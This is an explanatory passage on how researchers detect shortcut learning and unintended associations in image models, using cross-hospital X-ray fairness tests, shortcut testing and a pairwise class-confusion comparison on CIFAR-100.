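Testing a model on data from another source can expose associations that hold in only one place. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the Stanford X-rays to recognise healthy patients. On Stanford images, it wrongly labelled men and women healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, that error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women and 0.8 higher for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The researchers compared such gaps on data from the training source and from elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient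 characteristic. In five combinations, models that were fairer on data from the training source tended to be less fair elsewhere.

This check misses any association that both sources share. The race signal carried over between hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, and prejudices common throughout a society will probably appear in data from many places.

Researchers can also combine these approaches. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* measures how strongly a model encodes a characteristic and how fair its results are, then tests whether the two are correlated. This comes closer to testing whether the model uses the information than either measurement alone, but researchers still have to choose the characteristic in advance.

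For a signal meant to link whales and cows, one could look for unintended associations without guessing them in advance by training models with and without the signal and comparing how often they confuse every pair of classes. CIFAR-100 has 4,950 pairs, so about 250 would show a difference at the 5% significance level by chance alone. Finding the real changes would require repeated training runs and a stricter threshold. Even then, the search would miss links between a class and something the dataset doesn't label, such as a person's skin colour or the camera that took the picture.
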